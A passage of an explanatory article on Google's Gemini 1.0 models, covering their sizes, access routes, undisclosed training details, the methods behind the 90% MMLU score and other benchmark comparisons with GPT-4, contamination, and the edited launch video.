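# Gemini 1.0 (2023): what the models could do and what outsiders could test

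## What Gemini 1.0 was and what Google disclosed

Gemini 1.0 is a family of AI models that Google announced on 6 December 2023. The models accept text, images, audio and video, and come in three sizes: Ultra, the largest; Pro, a cheaper and faster model for a wide range of tasks; and Nano, small enough to run on a phone. In *Introducing Gemini* (2023), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, presented the family as the most capable Google had built.

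Ultra and Pro are closed models. Google does not release the files that make them up, so other people can use them only through Google's services. Most of what the public knows about them comes from Google's reports, tests that outsiders ran through those services, or a few groups that Google gave early access. The reliability of this evidence depends partly on how such models work and which version a tester used.

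### How a language model is made and reached

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of a word) is to come next. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The results depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and retrain the model.

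Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token across a very large body of material and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. A pre-trained model has learned a great deal, but it mainly continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. In post-training, the developer tunes the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Developers save versions of the model during training, called checkpoints, and one product name can cover several of them.

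Outsiders usually reach a closed model through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send prompts and receive answers. Often a separate safety filter blocks some prompts before they reach the model or some answers before they reach the user. A tester who gets nothing back may be unable to tell whether the model refused or the filter intervened.

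Black-box access lets a tester only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals or tuning, such as the probabilities behind each output token or a limited form of further training. White-box access gives full access to the model's internals, including its weights, activations (the intermediate numbers computed while processing a prompt) and gradients (how a change in each weight would change the output).

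### The sizes and the two tuned lines

The main source on the family is Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023). It gives parameter counts only for the two versions of Nano. Nano-1 has 1.8 billion and is meant for phones with little memory, and Nano-2 has 3.25 billion and is meant for phones with more. Google made both by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, and then stored each weight in 4 bits, where 16 is common. At half a byte per weight, Nano-1 needs about 0.9 gigabytes of memory and Nano-2 about 1.6, which a good phone has available.

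Google described Pro and Ultra by their purpose. It optimised Pro for cost and response time, and finished Pro's pre-training "in a matter of weeks" with a fraction of the resources used for Ultra. It described Ultra as the model for highly complex tasks, and Ultra produced the headline results of the launch.

Google also post-trained the family in two ways. It tuned the Gemini Apps models for conversation in its chatbot, which was called Bard until February 2024 and Gemini after that. It tuned the Gemini API models for developers to build into many kinds of products. So "Gemini Pro" in the chatbot and "Gemini Pro" in the API were different models with a common origin, and a result from one does not necessarily apply to the other.

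The first version of Google's *Gemini*, dated 6 December 2023, the day of the launch, did not explain this distinction. It had no section on post-training, only a footnote in which Google promised more detail before Ultra's general release. Google added the account of the two lines in a later version. *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* (Hsiao, 2023), the post that announced the new chatbot, had hinted at the distinction by saying that Bard would run a "specifically tuned version" of Pro.

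### Who could reach which model

Google released Pro first. From 6 December the public could talk to the tuned version in Bard, in English and with text prompts only, in more than 170 countries and territories, though not yet in Europe. A week later Google opened the API, which Gokturk and Banks (2023) announced in *It's time for developers and enterprises to build with Gemini Pro*. The API had one endpoint for text and another, Pro Vision, for text with images, and developers could send up to 60 requests a minute for free. They could access it through Google AI Studio, a free web tool, or Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform for businesses.

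Google held Ultra back in December for safety checks and further tuning, and said that selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts would try it first. The public later got access through Gemini Advanced, a paid tier of the renamed chatbot. According to Google's *Bard becomes Gemini*, the tier was available only in English, in more than 150 countries and territories, and cost $19.99 a month after a two-month free trial. The new mobile app came out the same day, which AARP's *In the AI Arms Race, Google Bard Morphs Into Gemini* gives as 8 February 2024.

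| Date | Model | Route | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2023 | Pro, tuned for chat | Bard | The public in 170+ countries and territories; English, text prompts |
| 6 December 2023 | Nano | Built into the Pixel 8 Pro phone | Owners of the phone; Android developers could sign up for an early preview |
| 13 December 2023 | Pro and Pro Vision | API, as a preview | Developers in 180+ countries and territories; free up to 60 requests a minute |
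| Announced December 2023 | Ultra | Early access | Customers, partners and safety experts whom Google selected |
| 8 February 2024 | Ultra, tuned for chat | Gemini Advanced | Subscribers in 150+ countries and territories; English |
| 15 February 2024 | Pro and Pro Vision | API on Vertex AI, general availability | Cloud customers |
| 15 February 2024 | Ultra | API | Customers on Google's allowlist |

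The last row is the least well documented. OODA Loop's *Google makes more Gemini models available to developers* (2024) reported on 15 February that Ultra was now generally available "via allowlist", and remarked that general availability does not usually work that way. Google Cloud's Vertex AI release notes have an entry for that day covering Pro and Pro Vision, but none for Ultra. In *How can I get access to Gemini Ultra in Vertex AI*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user zer0Tokens asked whether a startup could get access. Someone replied that approvals were at Google's discretion and suggested looking at the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro instead.

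From December 2023, independent researchers could run large automated tests on Pro through its API, but they could not do so on Ultra without Google's approval. MMLU, the exam benchmark featured most prominently in Google's launch, has about 14,000 questions. At 60 requests a minute, a script can put all of them to Pro in about four hours, with the same wording and settings each time. Gemini Advanced subscribers had to type their questions to Ultra into a chat window, and they were using the chat-tuned model.

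Both routes gave outsiders black-box access, or close to it. Gokturk (2023), in *Gemini, Google’s most capable model, is now available on Vertex AI*, advertised tools to customise a model with a company's own data and "even adjust model weights when required". One technique offered, low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals unchanged, so a customer can change how a model behaves without seeing inside it. That would count as grey-box access, but Google Cloud's release notes have no entry for tuning Gemini up to the end of March 2024, though they record the arrival of tuning for several older models. Vertex AI also came with safety filters, so testers there measured the model and its filters together.

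At first, outsiders had no access to some of the models' capabilities. In its technical report, Google described models that take in audio and can answer with images as well as text, but the API that opened in December returned only text. Gokturk's list of what developers' applications could process on Vertex AI at that point included text, code, images and video, but not audio.

### What the technical report gave and what it left out

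Google disclosed the models' general design but few details. The models are Transformer decoders, the standard architecture for language models, in which the calculation for each token draws on the tokens before it. Google had made "improvements in architecture and model optimization" but named only one, multi-query attention, a known technique that saves memory when the model handles long inputs. The context length, or how much material the model can take into account at once, is 32,768 tokens (32k).

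The report gives more detail on how the models handle images, video and sound. Google trained Gemini jointly on text, images, audio and video from the start. Pichai and Hassabis described the usual method as training separate components for each type of data and then stitching them together. The models take in video as a sequence of frames, which can be placed between passages of text. They take in audio as features from Google's Universal Speech Model, an existing speech system, so they can pick up nuances that a transcript would lose. They produce images as a series of image tokens, much as they produce text.

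The report describes the hardware in more detail than anything else. Google trained the family on two generations of its own chips, TPUv4 and TPUv5e, and used a large fleet of TPUv4 chips in several data centres for Ultra. These chips sit in groups of 4,096, which Google calls SuperPods. Hardware failures are common at this scale. Google expected "silent data corruption", in which a faulty chip returns wrong numbers without raising an error, to affect training every week or two, and it built tools to replay calculations and find the faulty chips. It also kept spare copies of the model's state in memory instead of relying on periodic saves to disk. With these changes, the share of time spent on useful new training steps rose from 85% to 97% for the largest job. The report does not give the number of chips or the length of Ultra's training run.

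Google trained Gemini 1.0 on web documents, books, code, images, audio and video, in many languages. It filtered the data for quality with hand-written rules and trained classifiers, and removed harmful content under its own policies. It also searched the data for test questions from its evaluations and removed any it found. It chose the mixture through experiments on smaller models, and raised the share of "domain-relevant data" towards the end of training. The report's short data section does not identify the websites or books, the amount of each kind of data, the domains that counted as relevant, or the total number of tokens.

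Google did not disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the computation used in training for either Pro or Ultra. These omissions matter little for checking a benchmark score, since a tester only needs to put the questions to the model, but they make it harder to compare Ultra with other models of its scale or to judge whether a surprising score is plausible for a model of that size.

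### Estimating the training compute

People outside Google can only estimate how much computation was used to train Ultra. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and there are two standard ways to count these operations.

One way starts from the hardware. The total is the number of chips, times the peak speed of a chip, times the length of the run, times the fraction of peak speed that the chips reached in practice. Google wrote that it combined SuperPods in multiple data centres, so there were at least two. A TPUv4 chip can perform at most about 275 trillion operations a second. Suppose that two SuperPods ran for 100 days at half of that speed:

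8,192 chips × 2.75 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second × 0.5 × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> operations

With eight SuperPods the answer would be 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the report gives no reason to prefer either number. The 97% figure doesn't help, because it measures how rarely training stalled, and the chips could have been running well below their peak speed throughout.

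The other way starts from the model. Training a Transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, so that

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Here Google did leave a clue. It set the number of tokens for its largest models by the approach of Hoffmann and colleagues, DeepMind researchers who worked out in 2022 how best to spend a fixed training budget. Their result was that parameters and data should grow in step, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. If D is 20 × N, then C is about 120 × N². A guess of 500 billion parameters gives 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a guess of one trillion gives 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>: double the guess and the estimate quadruples. If Ultra uses only part of its network for each token, as some large models do, N should count only that part, and the unspecified "improvements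 in architecture" leave this open.

The clue also links the three missing quantities, so if Google had published any one of them for Ultra, a reader could have estimated the other two. This would not have worked for Pro or Nano, because Google trained its smaller models on far more data than the rule prescribes, to get better performance from models that take little compute to run.

Analysts sometimes also estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is public. For Ultra, this method relies on Google's own scores. From the published facts alone, 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> are both defensible estimates, and a more precise figure requires guessing the size of the fleet or the model.

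### Google's score for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, measures how much AI developers make public. It scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover the resources that went into its main model, the model itself, and the model's distribution and use. The index doesn't measure safety, so a company with a dangerous model could still score well.

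For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked developers to report on every indicator. Two researchers scored each answer separately, agreeing 85.3% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores or disclose more. Google entered "Gemini 1.0 Ultra API" as its flagship, although most developers could not access it. Google scored 47 out of 100, compared with an average of 58 and a high of 85 among the fourteen developers. Only Amazon and Adept, a startup, scored lower.

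The first edition of the index, from October 2023, scored Google on an earlier model using the same 100 indicators. With Gemini, Google's score rose 40 percentage points on usage policy and 33 on model access, fell 20 points on training data, and did not change on compute. In the same round, about six other companies gave new information about how much compute they had used. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published a figure of 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations for its training run.

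The third edition of the index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave Google a score of 41, down six points, while the average fell 17 points to 40.69. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final. Google's two scores are not strictly comparable, because the researchers had rewritten the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy, and the model was now Gemini 2.5. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists Google among six companies that earned no points for basic information about the model, a group of indicators that includes its size and architecture.

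## Google's benchmark results and the 90% score on MMLU

The result Google featured most prominently at the launch was Ultra's score of 90.0% on MMLU, an exam for language models. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, and that it beat the best earlier results on 30 of 32 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions used to compare models. The public could not check these scores because it had no access to Ultra, but Google published enough about its methods to show how much the scores depend on them.

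### What MMLU measures

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and the largest version of GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, scored 43.9%.

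Hendrycks and colleagues reported 14,079 questions in the MMLU test set, but the version used to score models has 14,042. Some of those are repeats, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* page counts 13,937 distinct questions.

MMLU is usually run 5-shot, meaning that the prompt starts with five solved examples, or "shots", from the same subject. The new question follows, and then the word "Answer:". The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as its answer. The model doesn't write out any reasoning. The five examples come from a separate development set, and another 1,540 questions form a validation set, which testers can use to adjust their settings without using the test questions.

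The human-expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, and no group of experts sat the test. For questions taken from real exams, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score of the people who took those exams, which is about 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where they had no such figure, they made "an educated guess". The 89.8% is therefore an estimate of what a team of very good candidates would score if each answered only the questions in their own subject.

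### How Google reached 90.04%

Language models often do better on hard questions if they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A program can pick each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can produce many different chains and sometimes different answers. In greedy sampling, the program always picks the most likely token instead.

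Google combined the two in a method it named uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. For each question it worked like this:

1. Ultra writes 32 chains of thought, each ending in an answer.
2. A script counts the answers. If the share of chains that agree on the most common one is above a threshold, that answer stands.
3. If agreement is below the threshold, the script ignores all 32 chains and uses Ultra's greedy answer, given without any reasoning.

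With a threshold of 60%, for example, B is the answer if 24 of the 32 chains end in B. If 13 end in B, 11 in C and 8 in D, no option has enough support, and the script takes the greedy answer, even if that is A. Google reasoned that chains of thought can make the result worse when the model is clearly inconsistent. It chose the threshold for each model that worked best on the validation questions, so it didn't use the test answers to tune the method.

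The method requires a lot of computation. In a full run, Ultra generates about 463,000 answers instead of 14,042, and nearly all of them include several lines of reasoning. For Pro, Google used 8 reasoning chains per question.

The 90.04% also seems to come from a version of Ultra that the public never used. Google marked some scores in its main results table, including those on the programming test HumanEval, as coming from a post-trained model. The MMLU scores have no such mark, which implies that they come from the pre-trained Ultra. Google's products ran post-trained versions.

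### The ranking under each prompting method

Ultra's main competitor was OpenAI's GPT-4. Google tested GPT-4 through OpenAI's API in November 2023 with the same 32-chain method, and it scored 87.29%, 2.75 points below Ultra. In the 5-shot format, GPT-4 led by almost the same amount, with 86.4% to Ultra's 83.7%. Google reported both pairs of scores in its main table and two further comparisons in an appendix.

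| Method | Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Greedy answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Most common answer of 32 chains | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| 32 chains, with threshold and fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% | Ultra by 2.75 |

Ultra beats GPT-4 only with the method that Google invented. On direct answers, GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points with OpenAI's figure for GPT-4, but by almost nothing with Google's own measurement. Google did not explain why its score for GPT-4 differed from OpenAI's. It may have tested a later version of GPT-4 or used a slightly different prompt.

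Ultra's jump from 85.0% to 90.04% is surprisingly large for a method that creates no new answers. For each question the script only chooses between the vote and the greedy answer, so at least one of the two must have been right on 90% of the questions. If *a* is the percentage of questions on which both were right, then

84.0 + 85.0 − *a* ≥ 90.0, so *a* ≤ 79.0

That means that on at least 700 questions (5%), Ultra's greedy answer was right but the vote after reasoning was wrong. On at least 840 (6%), reasoning corrected a wrong greedy answer. These figures are minimums because they assume that the threshold always selected the correct answer when only one of the two was correct.

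The pattern was different for GPT-4: voting raised its score from 84.2% to 87.3%, and the fallback added nothing. The fallback was also unlikely to lower GPT-4's score, because the method becomes plain voting when the threshold is low enough. Judging from these figures, I think that Ultra's reasoning was less dependable than GPT-4's, and that Google had found a good way to detect when to ignore it.

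### Sampling error and the human-expert score

A different set of 14,042 questions of the same kind would have given Ultra a slightly different score. The standard error measures how large such differences usually are. For a score *p* on *n* questions it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.9004 × 0.0996 / 14,042) ≈ 0.0025

or about 0.25 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score should fall within two standard errors of the model's true accuracy, which here gives a range from 89.5% to 90.5%.

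Ultra's margin over the human-expert estimate was 0.24 points, or 34 questions, which is slightly less than one standard error. MMLU has about 105 repeated questions. A model whose true accuracy was exactly 89.8% would score 90.04% or higher about one time in six. That calculation only accounts for the uncertainty in Ultra's score, and the 89.8% estimate is partly guesswork, so it could be off by more than the margin. The result supports the claim that Ultra was about level with an estimate for strong exam candidates, but not the claim that it outperformed human experts.

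The standard error of the difference between Ultra's and GPT-4's scores is about 0.4 points, and probably less when both models answer the same questions. Ultra's 2.75-point lead with Google's method and its 2.7-point deficit in the 5-shot format are both more than six times that, so chance does not explain why the order reverses. The 0.2-point gap between the models' scores with greedy answers is small enough to be chance.

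In the same report, Google gave 95% confidence intervals for some results, such as its checks of factual accuracy, but not for its main benchmark scores.

### The dispute over the headline

Google's product page for Gemini showed Ultra at 90.0%, human experts at 89.8% and GPT-4 at 86.4%. GPT-4's score was labelled "5-shot", and according to a footnote, the evaluations of earlier models used "different prompting techniques". The chart gave Ultra a lead of 3.6 points, compared with 2.75 when both models used Ultra's prompting method. That exaggeration is fairly small, but the page also left out Ultra's own 5-shot score, which matters more because it would have shown GPT-4 ahead.

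Soon after the launch, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, responded that the full report did compare the models using the same methods, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* Pichai and Hassabis argued that the new method let Gemini "think more carefully" about difficult questions instead of relying on its first impression. Their argument has some merit, because the 5-shot format dates from 2020, when models could do little more than pick a letter, and few people would judge a physics student by answers given without any working. Google also gave GPT-4 the same 32 chains and its own threshold.

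Critics said the method favoured Ultra. Analytics India Magazine quoted one, Reddy, who noticed that Ultra's lead with 32 chains appeared only after "uncertainty routing" and concluded that GPT-4 was still the better model. The appendix confirms that the lead depended on this routing, since GPT-4 wins by 2.3 points with plain voting. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, patrickvonplaten's *Gemini vs. GPT4* listed only the results with comparable set-ups. Ultra led by half a point or less on two tests, and GPT-4 led by more on two others, including MMLU. The Decoder called Google's messaging "somewhat misleading".

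Running the same procedure on both models doesn't entirely settle whether the comparison was fair. Google developed the procedure while working on Gemini and had no particular reason to look for the prompts that suited GPT-4 best. Microsoft, as OpenAI's main partner, had a reason to look for them, and took only a couple of days to do it.

Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier*, published the week after the launch, tested GPT-4 on MMLU with Medprompt, a prompting method designed for medical exams. Medprompt combines the answers from several calls to the model. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with twenty. Microsoft then added simpler prompts and a rule that used the model's confidence to choose between their answers and Medprompt's, and noted that Google had used a related method. This version scored 90.10%, 0.06 points more than Ultra, a difference of about eight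 questions. It relied on token probabilities that OpenAI's public API did not yet provide, so other people could not immediately repeat it.

Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* objected that Microsoft had no access to Ultra, so it could not know what Ultra would have scored with Medprompt. That criticism is fair. The post made the same complaint about Google, which is less fair because Google did run GPT-4 through the API. The post also described Ultra's result as "32-shot", a common mistake at the time. The 32 refers to the number of answers the model produces, while shots are examples in the prompt.

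The published scores for GPT-4 range from 84.2% to 90.10%, and those for Ultra from 83.7% to 90.04%. Changing the method moves either model's score by about six points, more than twice the gap between the models under any one method. I don't think we can tell from MMLU which model was better. It is of little use for current models, since they score above 90%, as Phan (2026) pointed out in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

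### Mathematics, code and images

Several of Google's other comparisons also mixed methods. The table below gives the main ones, with the settings that Google reported.

| Benchmark | Content | Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 94.4%, most common of 32 answers | 92.0%, fine-tuned, 5-shot with reasoning |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 53.2%, 4-shot | 52.9%, 4-shot |
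| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning problems | 83.6%, 3-shot | 83.1%, 3-shot |
| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | 82.4, variable shots | 80.9, 3-shot |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 74.4%, 0-shot | 67.0%, 0-shot |
| Natural2Code | Short Python programs, unpublished | 74.9%, 0-shot | 73.9%, 0-shot |
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 87.8%, 10-shot | 95.3%, 10-shot |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 59.4%, one answer | 56.8%, one answer |

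When Google tested both models itself with the same settings, Ultra beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points on MATH, 0.5 on BIG-Bench Hard and 1.0 on Natural2Code. On 150 questions from American mathematics competitions in 2022 and 2023, Ultra solved 32% and GPT-4 solved 30%, a difference of three questions. On GSM8K, Google wrote that the earlier score of 92% used "the same prompting technique" as Ultra's 94.4%, but its table lists a different technique for the 92%.

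Ultra's biggest lead over GPT-4 on these text tests was on HumanEval. That test has only 164 problems, so the 7.4-point lead amounts to 12 problems, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 67.0% listed for GPT-4 was OpenAI's own earlier figure. Microsoft tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 87.8% on HumanEval, 68.42% on MATH and 95.27% on GSM8K, all without solved examples in the prompt. All three scores are higher than Ultra's, with a gap of about 15 points on MATH. The newer version, better prompts or both could explain why they are so much higher than the GPT-4 scores Google listed.

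MMMU is a benchmark of questions about charts, diagrams, paintings and other images across six disciplines. Ultra scored 59.4% with one answer per question, and 62.4% when Google took the most common of 32 answers. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 56.8% with one answer. Google announced an improvement of "more than 5 percentage points" and a lead in five of the six disciplines, but both claims compare Ultra's score from 32 answers with GPT-4V's score from one. With one answer each, Ultra led by 2.6 points overall and in four disciplines, while GPT-4V was ahead in business as well as science.

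### What the count of 30 out of 32 includes

The 32 tests covered text (12), images (9), video (6) and audio (5). Ultra missed the record on two of the text tests, HellaSwag and WikiLingua. On WikiLingua, which tests multilingual summarising, it scored 48.9, while PaLM 2, Google's previous model, scored 50.4.

The nine wins on images include two tests where an earlier Google model, PaLI-X, had scored higher. On VQAv2, which has questions about ordinary photographs, PaLI-X scored 86.1% and Ultra 77.8%. On AI2D, which uses science diagrams, PaLI-X scored 81.4% and Ultra 79.5%. Google had fine-tuned PaLI-X on training data for these tests but had not done so for Ultra, and it noted that this made the comparison uneven. Ultra's results on these two tests were therefore the best only among general models.

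For the video tests, Google gave the models 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip. Ultra scored 54.7% on the multiple-choice part of the Perception Test, where the best earlier result without task-specific training was 46.3%. Most of the video tests use YouTube clips, and Google could use only those still online in November 2023, so its test sets may differ a little from the ones used for the older scores.

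Google ran the five audio tests on Pro and Nano-1, not on Ultra, but counted all five among Ultra's records in the report's introduction.

Pro's scores got less attention, though Pro was the model people could use. It scored 79.13% on MMLU with 8 chains and 71.8% in the 5-shot format, compared with 70% for OpenAI's cheaper GPT-3.5. The two Nano models scored 45.9% and 55.8% in the 5-shot format. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon later retested Pro through the API.

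Google also measured how post-training changed the API version of Pro. Human raters found factual errors in 6.7% of answers from a version without special tuning for accuracy and in 3.8% of answers from the final version. When a question had no valid answer, the first version never acknowledged this, while the final one did so 69.3% of the time. Given differences this large, a pre-trained model's scores may not hold for the product.

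### AlphaCode 2

Google's most striking programming result came from AlphaCode 2, a system that uses Pro to solve programming contest problems, where entrants must find an algorithm as well as write the code. Google fine-tuned Pro on contest problems, and one copy wrote a very large number of candidate programs for each problem. The system then filtered these and grouped similar ones, and a second copy, tuned to judge programs, helped pick the most promising.

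Google tested AlphaCode 2 on 77 problems from 12 contests on the programming site Codeforces. It solved 33 of them (43%), while the original AlphaCode had solved 25%. Google estimated that AlphaCode 2 would beat 85% of entrants, up from about 50% for the original. With only 77 problems, the standard error on the 43% is nearly 6 points, but the 18-point improvement over AlphaCode is about three times that.

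Ordinary users of Pro got one answer at a time, without AlphaCode 2's special tuning or search. AlphaCode 2 is therefore evidence that a developer can get much more out of a mid-sized model than its public version suggests. Later models went much further. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in September that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved 10 of the 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest.

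### Contamination

A model can also score well on a benchmark from memory if its training data include the test questions or closely related text, a problem called contamination. MMLU is an obvious candidate because its questions came from free websites. Google removed the test questions from its training data, but this still leaves the related text.

A Google experiment shows how much training on related text can affect a benchmark score. Each question in HellaSwag describes an everyday situation, and the model must choose which of several continuations makes sense. Both the training set and the test questions were built from web pages. Google tuned the models on web extracts that matched the HellaSwag training set but were not in Gemini's pre-training data. After a hundred extra steps, a tiny amount of training for a large model, Ultra scored 96.0% and Pro 89.6%, both with one solved example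 in the prompt.

Google's official HellaSwag scores, measured with ten solved examples and without the extra tuning on website extracts, were 87.8% for Ultra and 84.7% for Pro. The tuned models were tested with a different number of examples, so Ultra's 8-point rise doesn't exactly measure the tuning's effect. Still, the rise was enough to turn Ultra's clearest loss to GPT-4 into a win, as GPT-4 scored 92.3% when Google tested it with one example. A reader who doesn't know a model's training data therefore can't tell whether a high HellaSwag score reflects common sense or exposure to the relevant websites. The results don't prove that GPT-4 had trained on such pages.

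The same doubt applies to Ultra's other scores, since Google did not disclose what "domain-relevant data" it used late in training. Interconnects mentioned rumours that companies were adding instruction data at the end of pre-training, which could raise benchmark scores. It also said that outsiders cannot explain the differences between models without seeing the data or the training code.

After training, Google checked again for leaked test data, found what it described as minor issues, and so decided not to report results on tests such as LAMBADA, in which a model must guess the last word of a passage. However, the report's appendix still lists LAMBADA among the seven tests Google used to compare the reasoning of its four model sizes.

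To avoid contamination, Google also used tests that were too new to be in the training data, such as the 2023 round of an annual translation competition. It also created Natural2Code, a test that resembles HumanEval but has problems that Google's staff wrote without using web sources. Ultra scored 74.9% on Natural2Code and 74.4% on HumanEval, so these results show no sign that leaked answers had inflated its HumanEval score. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval and 73.9% on Natural2Code, most likely because the 67.0% was out of date, while Google measured the 73.9% itself in November 2023.

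Google did not publish the Natural2Code problems, which keeps them out of future training data but also means that nobody else can check the scores. Google wrote the test, built one of the models being compared, and ran the comparison. A private test set held by an independent party would avoid that conflict of interest.

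## The launch video and outside tests of image understanding

On the day of the launch, Google published a video, "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI". A person draws, gestures and moves objects around on a table while talking to Gemini, which seems to watch and answer aloud immediately. It recognises a duck from a half-finished sketch, follows a ball of paper under moving cups and puts drawings of planets in order. Pichai shared the video the same day in a post saying that the best way to understand Gemini's capabilities was "to see them in action". Tom's Hardware reproduced the post in *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*.

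### How Google made the video

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson was the first to report that no such conversation took place. Google told Olson that it had made the video "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Deseret News (2023) quoted Olson as saying that the voice in the video "was reading out human-made prompts".

Google's own material supports this account. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post Google published alongside the video, presents several of the scenes as still pictures with typed questions. Google later confirmed the method to the BBC.

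Google had disclosed part of this from the start. DailyAI's *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* (2023) quoted text from the video's opening seconds in which Google described showing Gemini "a series of images". According to the law firm Kelley Drye, another line at the start read "Sequences shortened throughout". In the video's description, behind a "more" button, Google added that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers, and linked to Chen's post. The Express Tribune's *Google admits to staging Gemini AI demo video* was therefore wrong that the video had no disclaimer. But a viewer who read all three notices and didn't follow the link would still have believed that Gemini was listening to a person speak.

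### Rock, paper, scissors

At 2 minutes 45 seconds a hand makes a series of gestures in silence, and Gemini names the game. Chen's post opens with the same gestures, which Gemini first saw one at a time. It described the open hand correctly, took the fist for "a person knocking on a wooden door", and read the two raised fingers as a symbol for the number two. It named the game only after Chen showed it all three pictures together and gave it a hint. TechCrunch set the two versions side by side:

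| | In the video | In Google's post |
|---|---|---|
| What Gemini gets | A moving hand | Still pictures of all three gestures, shown together |
| Question | None | "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." |
| Answer | "I know what you're doing! You're playing Rock, Paper, Scissors!" | "You're playing rock, paper, scissors." |

The task shown in the video is much harder. Gemini would have to pick out the gestures as they happened, connect them over time, and work out without help that they belonged to a game. In the post, Chen had chosen the three moments that mattered and supplied the word "game". TechCrunch still thought it impressive that a model could do the easier version.

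The cup trick changed in a similar way. Chen numbered the cups, typed out where the ball started, and gave Gemini two solved swaps before asking about a third. Gemini only had to identify which two cups the hands were moving and update a line of text, so it never needed to see the ball. Chen admitted that Gemini sometimes seemed to make mistakes when two empty cups were swapped. In another scene, Gemini appears to invent a game in which the player guesses countries on a map. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* pointed out that in the post, the person explained the game and played an example round.

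Chen described the post as covering "some of the prompting approaches" behind the video, so the prompts in it may not be the exact ones used. Google seems to have tried several for the planets scene. In the video, the person asks only whether the drawings are in the correct order, but Chen's prompt adds "Consider the distance from the sun and explain your reasoning." Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Gemini, later posted a third version, which left out the hint about the sun but told Gemini that it was an expert on planets. Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity* reported that the researchers had edited together successful responses. Outsiders have no record of the unsuccessful ones, so they can't tell how many attempts a scene took.

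### Google's replies

Google's staff defended the video. A spokesperson told the BBC that it showed "real prompts and outputs from Gemini". Five days after the launch, Sissie Hsiao, the vice-president in charge of Bard, said at a conference that the video was "completely real" and that Google had shortened parts for brevity (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Vinyals wrote that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" and that his team had made it to inspire developers.

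These replies mostly didn't address the complaint. TechCrunch accepted that Gemini had probably produced the answers, and called the video fake because the interaction on screen had never happened. Vinyals more or less conceded this with the phrase "could look like". The claim that all the prompts were real is also hard to reconcile with the planets scene, unless Google had another version with the short question on its own.

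The National Advertising Division, which monitors advertising in the United States, later asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how fast. In September 2024, BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) announced that Google had agreed to remove the video from search results and show it only with Chen's post. The division did not rule on whether the video was misleading.

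### Two studies and the effect of refusals

By then, outsiders had long been testing Gemini on their own pictures. Three groups of researchers, most of them at Chinese institutions, published tests of Pro in December 2023 and January 2024, comparing it mainly with GPT-4V.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Challenger to GPT-4V?*, combined 105 figures of selected examples with a benchmark called MME. They also tested Sphinx, a model with public weights. They describe their prompts and images but don't say whether they reached Gemini through the chatbot or the API. To avoid testing the models' memory, they wrote all the questions themselves, used their own drawings and photographs for some of the images, and looked for internet images from after November 2023.

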